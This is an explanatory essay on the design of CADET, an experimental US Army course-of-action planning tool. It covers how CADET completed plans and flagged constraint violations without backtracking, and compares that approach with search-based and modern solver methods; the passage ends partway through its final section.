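# Showing Commanders an Infeasible Plan Instead of Backtracking: A Design Choice in AI-Assisted Military Planning

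## How a course of action is planned and what makes a plan infeasible

Military planning turns a mission into orders that units can carry out. In an army brigade or division, a few staff officers, usually short of time, do most of this work, and researchers have long tried to automate part of it. A planning aid takes the commander's outline of an operation and fills in which unit moves where, when, by which route and with how much fuel. The resulting plan may be infeasible because, for example, a battalion arrives too late, runs out of ammunition or meets an enemy it is too weak to beat. CADET, an experimental tool that the US Army first funded in 1996, completed such plans anyway and displayed them with the faults marked.

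### From the sketch to the order

US Army staffs follow a procedure called the military decision-making process. They receive a mission, analyse it, develop several courses of action, analyse each in detail, compare them, obtain the commander's decision and write the order. CADET's designers worked from the version in the Army's *FM 101-5* (1997). The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a newer reference guide for staffs, uses the same sequence.

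A course of action (COA) is an outline of one option for the whole operation. It consists of a sketch and a statement. The sketch is a map drawing that shows unit boundaries, suspected enemy positions, axes of advance, objectives and similar marks. The statement is a short text that gives the mission, the commander's intent, the task and purpose of each subordinate unit, and the main risks. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), the main account of CADET by its developers, reports that commanders typically want at least three such options. But *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired officer who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually develop the one option the commander asked for and add two throwaway options.

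Kott and colleagues reproduce part of a real staff product, a division's defence plan, that shows how much a sketch leaves open. Two brigades hold the line. The left brigade gives ground to draw the leading enemy regiment after it. When the enemy commits a second regiment on that side, the division lets it advance into engagement area Dagger, where attack helicopters, aircraft and rocket artillery strike it. A few arrows on a map convey this idea, but not when the helicopters take off, who suppresses the air defences along their route, or which drone watches for the second regiment.

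The staff settles these matters in COA analysis, which soldiers also call wargaming. For a division, with 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons to coordinate, Kott and colleagues estimate that three or four people need two to eight hours to expand the outline into hundreds of supporting tasks. At each step the staff asks how the enemy would react and how to respond. If friendly artillery fires, the enemy will try to locate the guns and fire back, so the staff must plan either to move the guns or to have a strike ready against the enemy's artillery. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) recommends playing each option against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action, if time permits.

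The staff records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods as columns and military functions as rows. In the Dagger plan, the rows include enemy action, intelligence, the main effort, the reserve, the rear area and fire support. Toward the end, the columns are only minutes apart, and the helicopters launch, cross the front line, reach covered positions and attack within about twenty minutes. One cell in the rear-area row reads "Accept risk with no TCF". A TCF is a tactical combat force, a unit kept back to deal with enemy troops who get behind the lines. The division had none to spare, so the officers who filled in the matrix by hand noted the gap in the plan and continued planning.

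After the wargame, the staff compares the options and briefs the commander, who may accept one, change it, merge two or have the staff develop another. The chosen option and its matrix become the basis of the order, though nobody expects the battle to follow the matrix cell by cell. According to Kott and colleagues, the purpose of the analysis is to determine whether the course of action is feasible, how likely it is to succeed against a particular enemy plan, and at which points units have to act together.

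### Infeasible and too risky

Staffs screen each course of action before those hours of analysis, and the U.S. Army guide gives five criteria for doing so. The course of action must be feasible, meaning that the force can accomplish it within available resources; acceptable, meaning that it is worth the cost or risk; and suitable, meaning that it solves the problem and is legal and ethical. It must also differ enough from the other options and be complete from start to finish. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* uses the same five criteria and defines feasibility in terms of time, space and resources. NATO's list is nearly identical but adds conformity to allied doctrine.

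A plan is infeasible if the force cannot carry it out, and too risky if the force can but the likely losses outweigh the gain. A division ordered to cross a river without bridging equipment has a feasibility problem. If it has the bridges but would probably lose half a battalion, the crossing is feasible, and someone has to judge whether reaching the far bank is worth the loss. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* separates the two judgements. A course of action must first pass the five standard tests and then a second set that the commander chooses, which may include limits on casualties or risk. Every plan carries some risk, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as a way to achieve objectives "within an acceptable level of risk".

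What counts as infeasible is less clear-cut in practice than on paper. Brender counts a plan as infeasible when it needs more resources than the force has "or can get", so a request to higher headquarters can make an infeasible plan feasible without changing any of its tasks. Major Brett Barton, an Army instructor, writes in *MDMP & Risk* (2025) that too much risk can make a course of action fail on feasibility or suitability as well as on acceptability, and that the staff must then reject it outright.

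NATO doctrine instructs staffs to adjust or reject an option that fails its tests, and not to present it to the commander. U.S. Army doctrine likewise has them change or eliminate it. But staffs first apply these tests to an outline. The courses of action that reach COA analysis are feasible "on the surface", as Kott and colleagues put it, and many faults appear only when someone has worked out the several hundred tasks the outline leaves out. NATO treats faults found at that stage more leniently. Staffs use the wargame to find and correct deficiencies, but its results "do not validate or invalidate a COA"; they are data points about risk and opportunity. CADET worked at this later stage, on concepts that a human commander had already thought sound.

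### Constraints and violations

In Army usage, a constraint is a restriction that a higher command places on a subordinate one, such as a line beyond which it may not fire, though the 2020 guide also uses the word for physical limits, such as the number of vehicles a bridge can carry in a given time. Planning software needs a broader definition, so here a constraint is any condition that a plan is meant to meet. A violation is a particular place where the plan fails to meet a constraint, and an infeasible plan is one with at least one violation according to the tool's own model. The tool may therefore label a plan infeasible when it would work on the ground, or find no violations in a plan that would fail there.

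CADET's designers name three kinds of violation, and time violations were by far the most common. A time constraint usually limits the gap between two events. In one of their examples, a unit must start seizing an objective between 30 minutes and two hours before the task of securing it starts. If the seizure starts at minute *a* and the securing at minute *b*, the condition is 30 ≤ *b* − *a* ≤ 120, so a schedule that starts them three hours apart exceeds the limit by an hour. In the Dagger plan, the matrix allows a helicopter battalion about fifteen minutes to reach its firing positions. A battalion that needs forty would arrive after the enemy regiment had moved on.

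People easily overlook time constraints. Ground, Kott and Budd, in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, found that officers who wanted continuous drone coverage of a target tended to leave out the hours each aircraft spends on refuelling and maintenance. Suppose a drone can watch for two hours, needs one hour to fly out and back, and then spends two hours on the ground. Its full cycle is five hours, so continuous coverage requires 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 aircraft, rounded up to three. A planner who forgets the time on the ground calculates 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and concludes that two are enough. The resulting plan looks complete but leaves the target unwatched for part of every cycle.

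A supply constraint requires a unit's stock, which is what it started with, minus what it has used, plus what it has received, to stay above a minimum throughout the plan. A battalion that starts with 100 units of fuel, burns 10 an hour and must keep 20 in reserve reaches its minimum after eight hours. If the next delivery comes at hour nine, the plan has a one-hour supply violation. Attacks easily cause such violations because every kilometre a unit advances lengthens the trip for its supply vehicles.

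A force ratio is the strength of one side in an engagement divided by the strength of the other, and the constraint sets a minimum for it. The U.S. Army guide gives historical planning minimums, friendly to enemy: 3:1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5:1 for a hasty attack, 1:3 for a deliberate defence, 1:6 for a delay and 18:1 for the leading element of a penetration. The figure for defence is based on an estimate that a defender has a better than 51% chance of defeating an attacker about three times as strong. A battalion that makes a deliberate attack on an enemy half its strength violates the constraint, because its ratio is 2:1 and the minimum is 3:1.

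This third kind is the closest to ordinary risk, because a force can physically attack at 2:1 but cannot use helicopters that have not arrived. The guide calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best", since they depend on things that are hard to measure, such as morale, leadership and time spent digging in. The minimum ratio also depends on how the task is labelled. If the left brigade in the Dagger plan faces an enemy four times its strength, it falls below the minimum for a deliberate defence but comfortably meets the minimum for a delay, and its commander more or less intends it to give ground slowly. A shortfall requires the staff to ask whether the course of action is feasible, but the responses the guide allows include requesting more troops, doing tasks one after another and asking whether the commander will accept risk in a less important part of the operation.

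### Backtracking, and a tool that mostly did without it

Backtracking is a standard search method in computer science for problems with many constraints. It makes choices one at a time and, on reaching a dead end, undoes a recent choice and tries another. People do the same when they plan a Saturday. Suppose the barber has openings at nine and eleven, and the parcel office is open only from nine to ten. Someone who books the haircut for nine finds no time left for the parcel, so they move the haircut to eleven. If the barber has only the nine o'clock slot, the search tries every combination and ends with no plan. The person could instead leave both errands at nine and mark the conflict. This can be more useful, because they may remember a neighbour who could pick up the parcel, an option the search didn't include.

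CADET stands for Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, though some documents use "Display" instead of "Development". Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began work on it in 1996 under a federal research programme for small businesses, and the Army awarded a $750,000 second phase the following year, according to Wikipedia's *Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool*. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later used the software in a project on future command posts, and two Army battle laboratories, at Fort Leavenworth and Fort Huachuca, built it into their own experimental systems.

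CADET's input was an electronic version of the sketch and statement, which typically included 5 to 50 units, the terrain and boundaries, 2 to 20 high-level activities for both sides, and a similar number of time constraints between those activities. In about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop of the day, CADET expanded this into up to 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, expected losses, fuel and ammunition use, and likely enemy reactions. It displayed them as a synchronization matrix or as movements on a map. CADET was a knowledge-based program that used rules about tasks and units that its developers had drawn from military experts, and it did not learn from data.

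CADET remained a prototype, and work on it ended in 2002. Its ideas influenced RAID, a DARPA programme that started in 2004 and focused on reasoning about an adversary in real time. According to Wikipedia, the Army and the Marine Corps adopted a technology that came out of RAID.

With a few minor exceptions, CADET did not backtrack. When it could not satisfy a constraint, it completed the plan and highlighted the violations. This conflicts less than it appears to with NATO's rule that a failing option should not reach the commander, because the first person to see a CADET plan was normally a staff officer, who could edit it or change the original concept before briefing anyone. Still, CADET showed a person a plan that was infeasible by the program's own rules. The design question is whether a planning aid that cannot meet every constraint should undo its earlier choices and search again,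 or finish the plan, mark the violations and leave a person to decide what to do about them.

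## How CADET completes a plan that breaks its constraints

CADET built a plan in one forward pass. It broke large tasks into smaller ones, gave each small task a time and a unit, and kept those assignments while it worked on the rest. Kott and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode, which outlines a program in a mixture of code and English. The pseudocode leaves out what CADET did when a task would not fit, and the evidence for that step is a few sentences of prose.

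### Expanding the outline

The procedure starts from the electronic version of the sketch and statement. Each unit's entry gives its side, type, size, location and strength. For example, an enemy tank company might be listed at 0.80 of full strength. The map is a list of 50 to 500 items, such as boundaries, objectives and the corridors that vehicles can use. Each of the 2 to 20 high-level activities has a type and a target, and may list the units that could carry it out.

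CADET then repeats a short cycle. It picks the most pressing activity that it has not yet planned, adds the detailed activities needed to carry it out, works out when each of them could happen, and assigns an activity to a unit. A counter tracks the number of new activities. When it reaches ten, CADET ends the increment, collects everything that still needs planning and begins another. The program checks the counter only between expansions, so if it stands at nine and the next expansion adds eight activities, the increment ends at 17. Increments typically contained 10 to 20 activities, or about 5% of a finished plan. Kott and colleagues observed that much larger and much smaller increments both produced worse plans. They reasoned that a modest increment can build on earlier decisions without committing the program to many later ones.

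How pressing an activity is depends on how tight its time constraints are and on the priority the knowledge base assigns it. For example, artillery that the division controls directly gets a high priority for laying a minefield, and a task supporting a secondary attack gets a low one. Schedulers often place the most restricted tasks first, because a task that must happen in one particular twenty-minute period is harder to fit in than one that can happen at any time that afternoon. The order matters more in a program that does not backtrack, because it does not move tasks once it has placed them.

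The published prose describes an "earliest-first" rule for choosing activities, but the pseudocode breaks ties in favour of the activity with the later deadline. The pseudocode also joins the two criteria with "or", so if one activity is more restricted and another has the higher priority, CADET picks whichever comes later in its list.

Expansion follows rules in the knowledge base. Kott and colleagues print one in detail, for minefields that artillery lays by firing mines from a distance. CADET first projects the state of the battlefield at the earliest time the task could start. It then lists the artillery units that could do the job and finds where they will be by then and the nearest point from which they could reach the target area. If the guns are out of range, the rule adds a move, with the constraint that it must end before the firing starts. If they are also low on fuel, the rule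 adds a refuelling stop, with the constraint that it must end no more than 30 minutes before the move starts.

The same part of the knowledge base estimates the firing time by dividing the number of rounds needed by the unit's rate of fire. Suppose the minefield has six aiming points that need 24 rounds each, and the unit has six guns that each fire two rounds a minute. The task then takes (6 × 24) ÷ (6 × 2) = 12 minutes.

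CADET has a more elaborate rule for movements. It finds a route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, and can weight the search toward speed or cover. It then goes through the route segment by segment and determines what the unit would have to do on each one. The unit marches along open stretches, but if an enemy company is on the road, CADET chooses a different activity based on whether the unit is trying to seize an objective or only pretending to attack. Each new activity must start within two hours of the end of the previous one, and CADET updates its projection of the battlefield before it processes the next segment.

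Each type of activity has only one expansion procedure, which contains all the alternatives and checks them in a fixed order. The designers considered storing the alternatives as separate rules and having the program search for the one that worked out best later in the plan, but they decided against it because there were few alternatives and they wanted to avoid search. CADET therefore chooses an expansion based only on the projected situation, and does not go back and try another if the first causes a problem later in the plan.

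### Adding the enemy's reactions

Expansion also adds the enemy's probable response. CADET's rules copy the staff wargame's sequence of action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction.

One example in the paper is a passage of lines, in which one brigade moves through the positions of another to reach the enemy. Both brigades are vulnerable to artillery during it. The rule for a passage of lines checks for enemy artillery within range of the crossing point and, if it finds any, adds an enemy bombardment that starts 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. The bombardment is also an activity with its own rule, which checks for friendly artillery within range and adds two tasks, one to locate the enemy guns and one to fire back at them. Both tasks start when the bombardment does, so the plan has units ready to respond at once.

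The chain ends there, at a fixed depth of three steps. Kott and colleagues found in their experiments that going deeper produced a lot of detail that did not help the user. Each further step depends on whether the previous one happens, and by the fourth there is too much uncertainty for detailed planning to be worthwhile.

When CADET's knowledge base contains several possible enemy reactions to an action, the state of the battlefield determines which of them the program adds. It never plays out the alternatives to find the enemy's best move. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, call the impression that CADET's plans look several moves ahead "largely an illusion". CADET plans backwards from the key events that a person has put in the outline, so its preparations for an enemy action appear in the plan well before that action. A rule may also give the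 enemy a reaction that would expose its own forces to a devastating counteraction. An intelligent enemy would probably not react that way, and a large part of the plan would then depend on an event that never happens.

These rules also affect which faults CADET can detect. If no friendly artillery is within range of the enemy guns, the published rule for returning fire adds no task to the plan. The plan still includes the bombardment and the losses it causes, but CADET has no violation to mark, so the user has to notice that the return fire is missing.

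### Narrowing the time windows

Before CADET sets an exact time for an activity, it works out which times are still possible. Every activity has a window of possible start times and another of possible end times, along with a minimum and maximum duration. Each time constraint links the start or end of one activity to the start or end of another.

In the example from the previous section, SEIZE must start between 30 minutes and two hours before SECURE starts. Suppose SECURE can start at any time from 8:00 to 9:00. SEIZE can then start no earlier than 6:00, which is two hours before 8:00, and no later than 8:30, which is half an hour before 9:00. If other constraints have already limited SEIZE to between 5:00 and 7:00, CADET keeps only the overlap, 6:00 to 7:00. In general, if SEIZE has the window [*a*₁, *a*₂] and SECURE has the window [*b*₁, *b*₂], in minutes, the new window for SEIZE is

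[max(*a*₁, *b*₁ − 120), min(*a*₂, *b*₂ − 30)].

Computer scientists call this constraint propagation, because one change leads to others. If a bombardment has to start 15 to 30 minutes before SEIZE, the new window for SEIZE means the bombardment must start between 5:30 and 6:45. That may limit when the guns can refuel. CADET follows these links from activity to activity, including links between a large task and the smaller ones that make it up.

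The developers also had to decide what "start" means. An attack could start when the unit sets off, when it enters the target area or when it first fires on the enemy. Ground and colleagues found that officers who wanted two activities to start together usually cared about first contact with the enemy rather than when the vehicles began to move. CADET therefore gives each type of activity an anchor point and applies its time constraints to that point. For SEIZE, the anchor point is the first movement inside the area the unit must seize. If a battalion needs three hours to get there, measuring from its departure would make the whole schedule wrong by three hours.

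Sometimes the windows do not overlap. Suppose CADET expands SEIZE and finds that the battalion cannot enter the area before 7:15. SEIZE would have to start after 7:15 and before 7:00, so its window is empty and the plan has a time violation.

Kong, Lee and Li (2017), in *Multiagent Simple Temporal Problem*, studied problems that consist entirely of time constraints like the one between SEIZE and SECURE. They proved that repeated narrowing is enough to solve them. If any window becomes empty, no schedule can satisfy all the constraints. If narrowing finishes with at least one time left in every window, giving each event its earliest remaining time satisfies all the constraints. A program can therefore solve these problems without guessing, so it never has to backtrack.

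Military planning is harder because a battalion can do only one thing at a time. If two tasks need the same battalion, either could go first, and a single time window cannot represent "before or after". The program has to choose an order, and one that works at first may later leave no time for a third task. Kong and colleagues' proof does not cover such conflicts.

CADET also does less narrowing than their method requires. Its pseudocode applies each constraint only once in a propagation cycle, which saves time but may leave some windows wider than they should be. It also skips any activity that is already scheduled. If CADET has scheduled SEIZE for 6:00 and later information favors 6:45, SEIZE stays at 6:00. A planner with backtracking could go back and change the start time.

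### Assigning a unit and counting the cost

CADET next looks for a unit to do the task. It takes the first candidate on the list and calculates how long the task would take that unit. It then tries the possible start times from earliest to latest and accepts the first one at which the unit is free and can finish on time. If none works, CADET removes the unit from the list and tries the next. This small search is not backtracking, because CADET does not undo any decision it has already made about the task.

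Kott and colleagues originally intended to use a more sophisticated scheduling method that combined search with estimates of where the worst bottlenecks would be. They switched to these simpler rules because the rules ran faster and users found the results easier to understand.

When CADET finds a place for the task, it records what the task will consume. For the minefield, this is the 144 rounds and the fuel the guns use while stationary. If the task involves fighting, CADET also estimates the losses on both sides with a formula adapted from the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Later expansions can use these figures, so a unit that has used most of its fuel may get a refuelling stop before its next move.

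The published test for a suitable place checks only time and availability, not whether the unit will have enough ammunition or be strong enough to win. CADET assigns an attack to a battalion that is free at the right time, even if the battalion would fight at a force ratio of 1:1. In a sample run that Kott and colleagues reproduce, CADET keeps giving one unit work over eight successive time periods while its tank ammunition falls from 59% to 31% of its full stock and its fuel from 64% to 42%. CADET shows supply shortages and poor force ratios in its running totals but still schedules the task, so a person has to deal with them.

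CADET responds to some supply problems as they develop. According to Ground and colleagues, it models the trips that supply vehicles make between the rear and the fighting units. When an advance makes these trips too long to support the planned pace of operations, CADET prompts the planner to move the supply base closer. If the base cannot move in time, CADET shows how the reduced support will limit the fighting unit, but it does not slow the attack on its own.

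### When no unit or time fits

Suppose only one artillery battalion is close enough to lay the minefield. The firing takes 12 minutes and has to start between 9:00 and 9:10. But CADET has already assigned this battalion to fire back at enemy guns from 8:55 to 9:30. CADET tries every start time from 9:00 to 9:10 and finds the battalion busy at all of them. It removes the battalion from the list of candidates, which leaves the list empty.

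In this case, the published scheduling loop ends because it has run out of units, and no line of the pseudocode deals with the leftover task. The part that narrows time windows also has no step for a window that has become empty. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the main loop could return to the unscheduled minefield forever. The real program must have had a step that the published version omits.

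Ground and colleagues write that when CADET could not find a solution without over-committing its resources, it marked the affected activity as "questionable" and continued planning. The user could then accept or correct the over-commitment once a more complete plan was available. Kott and colleagues describe the same behaviour for constraint violations in general. In the example, the minefield would stay in the plan, marked as questionable, and the officer would see that the battalion had two jobs at 9:00.

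Neither paper explains how CADET chose which of several candidate units to over-commit, or what time it gave to an activity whose window was empty. Ground and colleagues use the word "questionable" only for over-committed resources, so it is unclear whether CADET marked late arrivals and poor force ratios the same way.

Kott and colleagues also write that CADET avoided backtracking "with a few minor exceptions", but they do not list them. The program may therefore sometimes have tried to make limited repairs to the plan before it marked a violation. The word "minor" suggests that this was rare, but readers cannot tell which kinds of conflict CADET tried to resolve and which it passed straight to the user.

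A mark means only that the task did not fit around the decisions CADET had already made, not that the task is impossible. In the example, CADET might have avoided the conflict if it had scheduled the minefield first, or if it had assigned a battery farther away to fire back. CADET's designers left it to the officer to change those earlier decisions because they thought the officer would often know of a remedy that the program lacked.

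Some time violations do prove that the constraints conflict. Suppose the commander's outline requires SEIZE to start at least 30 minutes before SECURE, SECURE to start by 9:00, and SEIZE to start after 8:45. SEIZE would have to start both by 8:30 and after 8:45, which is impossible before CADET has scheduled anything. Rearranging units cannot help, so the commander has to change one of the three requirements. An officer would treat this violation differently from the double-booked battalion, which a little reshuffling might fix. But the published descriptions do not mention any label showing the user which kind of violation a mark represented.

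Continuing after a violation can also cause problems later in the plan, because CADET builds each increment on the earlier ones. If its projection of the battlefield includes the minefield, later tasks may depend on it. A company might be assigned to hold a road on its own because the mines are supposed to slow the enemy down. As Ground and colleagues describe it, CADET marks the affected activity, here the minefield. The company's task may carry no mark, although it will fail if the battalion never fires the mines. An officer who accepts the violation therefore has to work out what else in the plan relies on the marked task.

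### Editing and rerunning the plan

When describing the enemy-reaction rules, Kott and colleagues say the process involves no backtracking "except for the user-driven backtracking". The user looks at the finished plan, decides which earlier choice caused the problem, and changes it.

The officer could do this in two main ways. One was to edit the detailed plan directly, for example by having another battery return fire. The other was to change the original outline, perhaps by starting the whole attack half an hour later, and run CADET again. A typical run took about 20 seconds, and the designers wanted the tool to work somewhat like a spreadsheet, in which the user changes one figure and sees the others update. Users typically arrived at a satisfactory plan within 5 to 30 minutes. They presumably spent most of that time reading the plan and deciding what to change, since even ten runs would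 take less than four minutes.

On a new run, CADET expands the whole outline again rather than repairing only the marked task. A later start may change which activities are most restricted, and therefore the order in which CADET places them. The new plan may remove the original violation but introduce another elsewhere. Direct editing lets the officer fix one conflict without changing the other assignments, but the officer then has to find out how the edit affects the rest of the plan.

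*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes an Army experiment in 2000 in which officers at Fort Leavenworth tried this process using several linked programs. The officers drew the sketch in one program and wrote the statement in another, and CADET turned the combined result into a detailed plan. They could then change the plan or return to the sketch and statement. They edited about 10–15% of the entries in the synchronization matrix by hand.

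The officers also asked for changes in the matrix to appear automatically in the sketch and statement, which the system did not do. Without this feature, an officer who corrected a plan by moving a task in the matrix and then altered the sketch would presumably have had to move the task again after the new run. CADET itself took 20 seconds, but the full cycle was less smooth. Rasch and colleagues had to teach the officers how to pass files from one program to the next and how to avoid situations that tended to crash the system.

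If a violation came from a faulty rule, editing the plan would fix it only once. The knowledge base might overestimate how long a unit needs to refuel, and CADET would then report the same false conflict in every plan. The developers therefore included a point-and-click tool that let officers who were not programmers add or replace rules in the field. The tool could handle perhaps the majority of activity types. The rest needed more complicated calculations than it supported.

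Users could also catch problems earlier by expanding the plan about ten tasks at a time, inspecting each increment and making changes before CADET continued. An officer who worked this way could have seen the double-booked battalion as soon as the conflict arose, and moved one of its tasks before CADET planned anything that depended on the minefield.

According to Kott and colleagues, users typically stepped through the process only a few times. Once they knew the system and trusted its conclusions, they had it expand the whole plan at once. The designers had expected people to work mainly this way. They had put less emphasis on mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program take turns building the plan, because it takes more of the user's time and because they thought researchers still understood it poorly.

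The users' habit fits the designers' view that people judge a violation best when they can see the whole plan. But Kott and colleagues report the habit as a general observation, without figures, and attribute it to the trust users had come to place in the program. They do not say whether the users had checked enough plans to justify that trust. The habit also meant that an officer first saw a conflict after CADET had finished the plan, which might by then contain several hundred other tasks.

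## What backtracking search would return instead

When CADET flags a task that does not fit, backtracking search can show whether different earlier choices would have made room for it. But the search takes longer, and in its basic form it returns no plan when it fails.

### One small example, planned twice

Suppose two tasks, A and B, each need a unit for the whole hour from 9:00 to 10:00. Unit 1 or unit 2 can do A, but only unit 1 can do B.

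A planner that never revises its choices begins with task A and assigns the first unit on its list, unit 1. When it gets to task B, unit 1 is busy and no other unit can do the job, so it leaves B in the plan with a flag. A backtracking planner reaches the same dead end, but then returns to A, assigns unit 2 instead and gives unit 1 to B. The resulting plan includes both tasks and has no violations.

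Now suppose unit 2 has broken down, so A and B both need unit 1. The planner that never revises still puts A on unit 1 and flags B. The backtracking planner finds no unit for B, goes back to A, finds no other unit for A and reports failure. The officer now knows that the constraints cannot all hold, but has no plan to look at.

In the first case, B is flagged because the search didn't find a feasible plan, even though moving A to unit 2 would remove the violation without giving anything up. In the second, no feasible plan exists, so someone has to delay a task, borrow another unit or drop something. An officer who mistakes the first case for the second may accept a risk, or ask the commander to change the concept, when the plan only needed a different unit for A.

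Even "none exists" covers only the options in the program's model, which might leave out a neighbouring brigade that could lend a unit.

CADET's rule for choosing the next task does not remove the ambiguity, because it ignores how many units can do each task. A and B have the same time limits, so if A has the higher priority, CADET places A first and may give it the only unit that can do B. Constraint programmers often place the task with the fewest options first. With that rule, B would get unit 1, A would get unit 2, and the first version of the example would need no backtracking.

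Counting options is not enough on slightly larger problems. Suppose tasks A, B and C fall in the same hour. A can use unit 1 or 2, and B and C can each use unit 1 or 3. Every task has two options, so counting them doesn't determine which task to assign first. If the planner starts by assigning unit 1 to A, B and C both need unit 3, and the planner flags one of them. But a plan with A on unit 2, B on unit 1 and C on unit 3 would work. A good ordering rule makes false conflicts rarer, but it cannot show that a particular conflict is real.

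A tool can check whether an omitted task was impossible or just displaced by others, one task at a time. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes a method that shows operators of imaging satellites why the scheduler left out a request. The method forces the missing request into the schedule and solves the problem again. If no schedule can include it, the request is impossible under the current constraints. Otherwise, the operator learns which other requests it would push out. In a test with ten requests, the scheduler placed only one. Seven of the other nine were impossible, and two were possible but would have displaced something more valuable, a difference that a simple flag on each omitted request would not have shown.

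### The cost of searching

If three units can each do any of 20 tasks, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the tasks. A computer that checks a million assignments a second would need almost an hour to check them all. Each extra task triples the time, so 40 tasks would take about 385,000 years. CADET's plans had up to 500 actions, and the program also had to choose times and routes.

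Search programs avoid most of this work by abandoning bad plans early, which is called pruning. Suppose the first two tasks need the same hour and the search has assigned both to unit 1. It can abandon that plan immediately, because no assignment of the other 18 tasks can fix the conflict. That one check rules out 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, complete assignments.

Programs also save time by working out what caused a dead end. Suppose task 20 fails because tasks 3 and 7 occupy the only two units that can do it. Plain backtracking first revises task 19, then task 18, and may go through 3¹² = 531,441 combinations for tasks 8 to 19 before it gets back to task 7. A program that learns from conflicts records that tasks 3 and 7 cannot both keep those units, returns straight to task 7 and never tries that combination again. Planning researchers call the recorded combination a nogood, or conflict set.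 *Generalized Conflict-directed Search for Optimal Ordering Problems* (2021) applies the idea to the order of tasks. When a supporting solver finds that part of an ordering cannot work, the main search avoids other orderings that contain the same conflict.

*Interactive Course-of-Action Planning Using Causal Models* (Kuter, Nau and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that helps military planners choose which actions a coalition should take, using a model that estimates each plan's chance of success. With 22 yes-or-no decisions there are about 4.2 million possible plans, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 485 days. The program instead calculates upper and lower limits on the success of a half-finished plan and recommends the next decision, which cuts the estimated time to less than 70 minutes. Part of that reduction comes from recommending whichever decision most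 raises the lower limit at each step, without comparing all the complete plans. The program therefore isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, although its recommendations did lead to the best plans in the developers' tests.

Modern solvers can often keep the guarantee. *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem* (Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Airbus on a problem that resembles CADET's scheduling step. Planners at an aircraft factory assign about 68 transport jobs per shift to teams with different qualifications. One example shift in the paper has nine teams, and 68 jobs could in principle be divided among nine teams in 9⁶⁸ ways, a 65-digit number. When the jobs had fixed times, the commercial solver Gurobi found the smallest workable number of teams for every shift in under a second and proved that no smaller number would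 work.

The problem became much harder when the solver also had to choose the times. Google's OR-Tools solver proved that its answer was the best for only about 100 shifts, and for about 100 more after the researchers first calculated a minimum number of teams. So a search today may still run out of time with neither a plan without violations nor a proof that none exists. An accurate display would have to label that outcome separately.

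### The designers' five reasons

Kott and colleagues gave five reasons for leaving backtracking out of CADET, and concluded that it would be "largely useless".

Kott and colleagues wanted to keep the program fast and avoid complicating it further, since it already combined several kinds of calculation. They considered this reason less important than those about the user, and modern computers and solvers have weakened it the most.

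But the factory results only partly apply to CADET. The factory's planners know the list of jobs in advance, no enemy reacts to their trucks, and each job's duration includes the drive back to base, so the solver does not have to plan routes. CADET creates its tasks as it plans. If it moved an attack to another battalion, it would have to recalculate the route, the fuel, the losses and the enemy's reaction, and some later tasks might no longer belong in the plan. A faster computer shortens the calculation, but somebody still has to write a program that correctly undoes the original assignment and everything that followed from it. A simpler option would be to let CADET finish, give its list of tasks to a modern solver to look for better assignments, and then recalculate the losses and enemy reactions to check that the new plan still makes sense.

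The designers' second reason was that officers often knew ways to fix or tolerate a violation that were missing from the knowledge base. Faster solvers do not change this, because a search cannot use a fact that the model lacks. Bleukx and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2025 when they proposed showing factory planners several repaired schedules, which the planners could adapt or combine using their own experience.

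But this reason applies mainly to conflicts that remain after a search. If unit 2 is free and the model includes it, the program can make the swap without the officer's special knowledge. People may also miss such repairs when they involve more than one move. In the factory study, restoring a disrupted schedule required moving an average of 8 to 23 jobs to different teams, depending on what the solver prioritized preserving.

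A backtracking search could make the officer's knowledge harder to use. It might avoid a ten-minute delay by taking an artillery battery away from the main attack, a trade the officer would consider bad. The plan would have no flag at that point, so the officer might not notice it. CADET's unrepaired plan would at least have shown the delay.

Kott and colleagues also argued that officers resolve violations best when they can see the whole plan. This is an argument against a search that reports failure and stops, but a program can search and still display the best plan it found. *Partial constraint satisfaction* (Freuder and Wallace, 1992) described methods for this four years before work on CADET began, so the need to see a complete plan was not a reason to avoid search altogether.

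The fourth reason was that in a fight where both sides use everything they have, the solution often lies at the boundary of the constraints. Suppose the most promising attack has a force ratio of 2.9:1 and the planning minimum is 3:1. A search that treats the minimum as absolute rejects this attack just as it would reject one at 1:1, and may return a much slower plan that reaches 3.1:1. This is a good argument against treating rules of thumb as absolute limits, but a weaker one against search, because a program can also search with flexible limits. Flags have a similar problem, since an attack at exactly 3:1 gets no flag although it is hardly safer than one at 2.9:1.

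Finally, violations often pointed to faults in the course of action itself, which CADET was not meant to change. When start times contradict each other, as those for SEIZE did in the previous section, backtracking would only spend time confirming the contradiction.

That confirmation is useful, though, because a commander should know the concept is at fault before changing it. The fifth reason therefore supports searching first and then giving the problem back to a person.

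Kott and colleagues did not report how many of CADET's violations backtracking search would have removed. Running both kinds of planner on the same outlines and counting the remaining violations would have shown this. If search would have removed very few, they were right to call backtracking largely useless, but if it would have removed most, officers were spending their time on conflicts the program could have fixed.

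### Searching first and flagging what remains

A problem is over-constrained when no solution can satisfy all its constraints. For such problems, Freuder and Wallace proposed looking for a solution that satisfies as many constraints as possible, and they adapted backtracking to find one. Barták (1998), in *Guide to Constraint Programming*, explains that the approach also suits problems that may have a solution but would take too long to solve.

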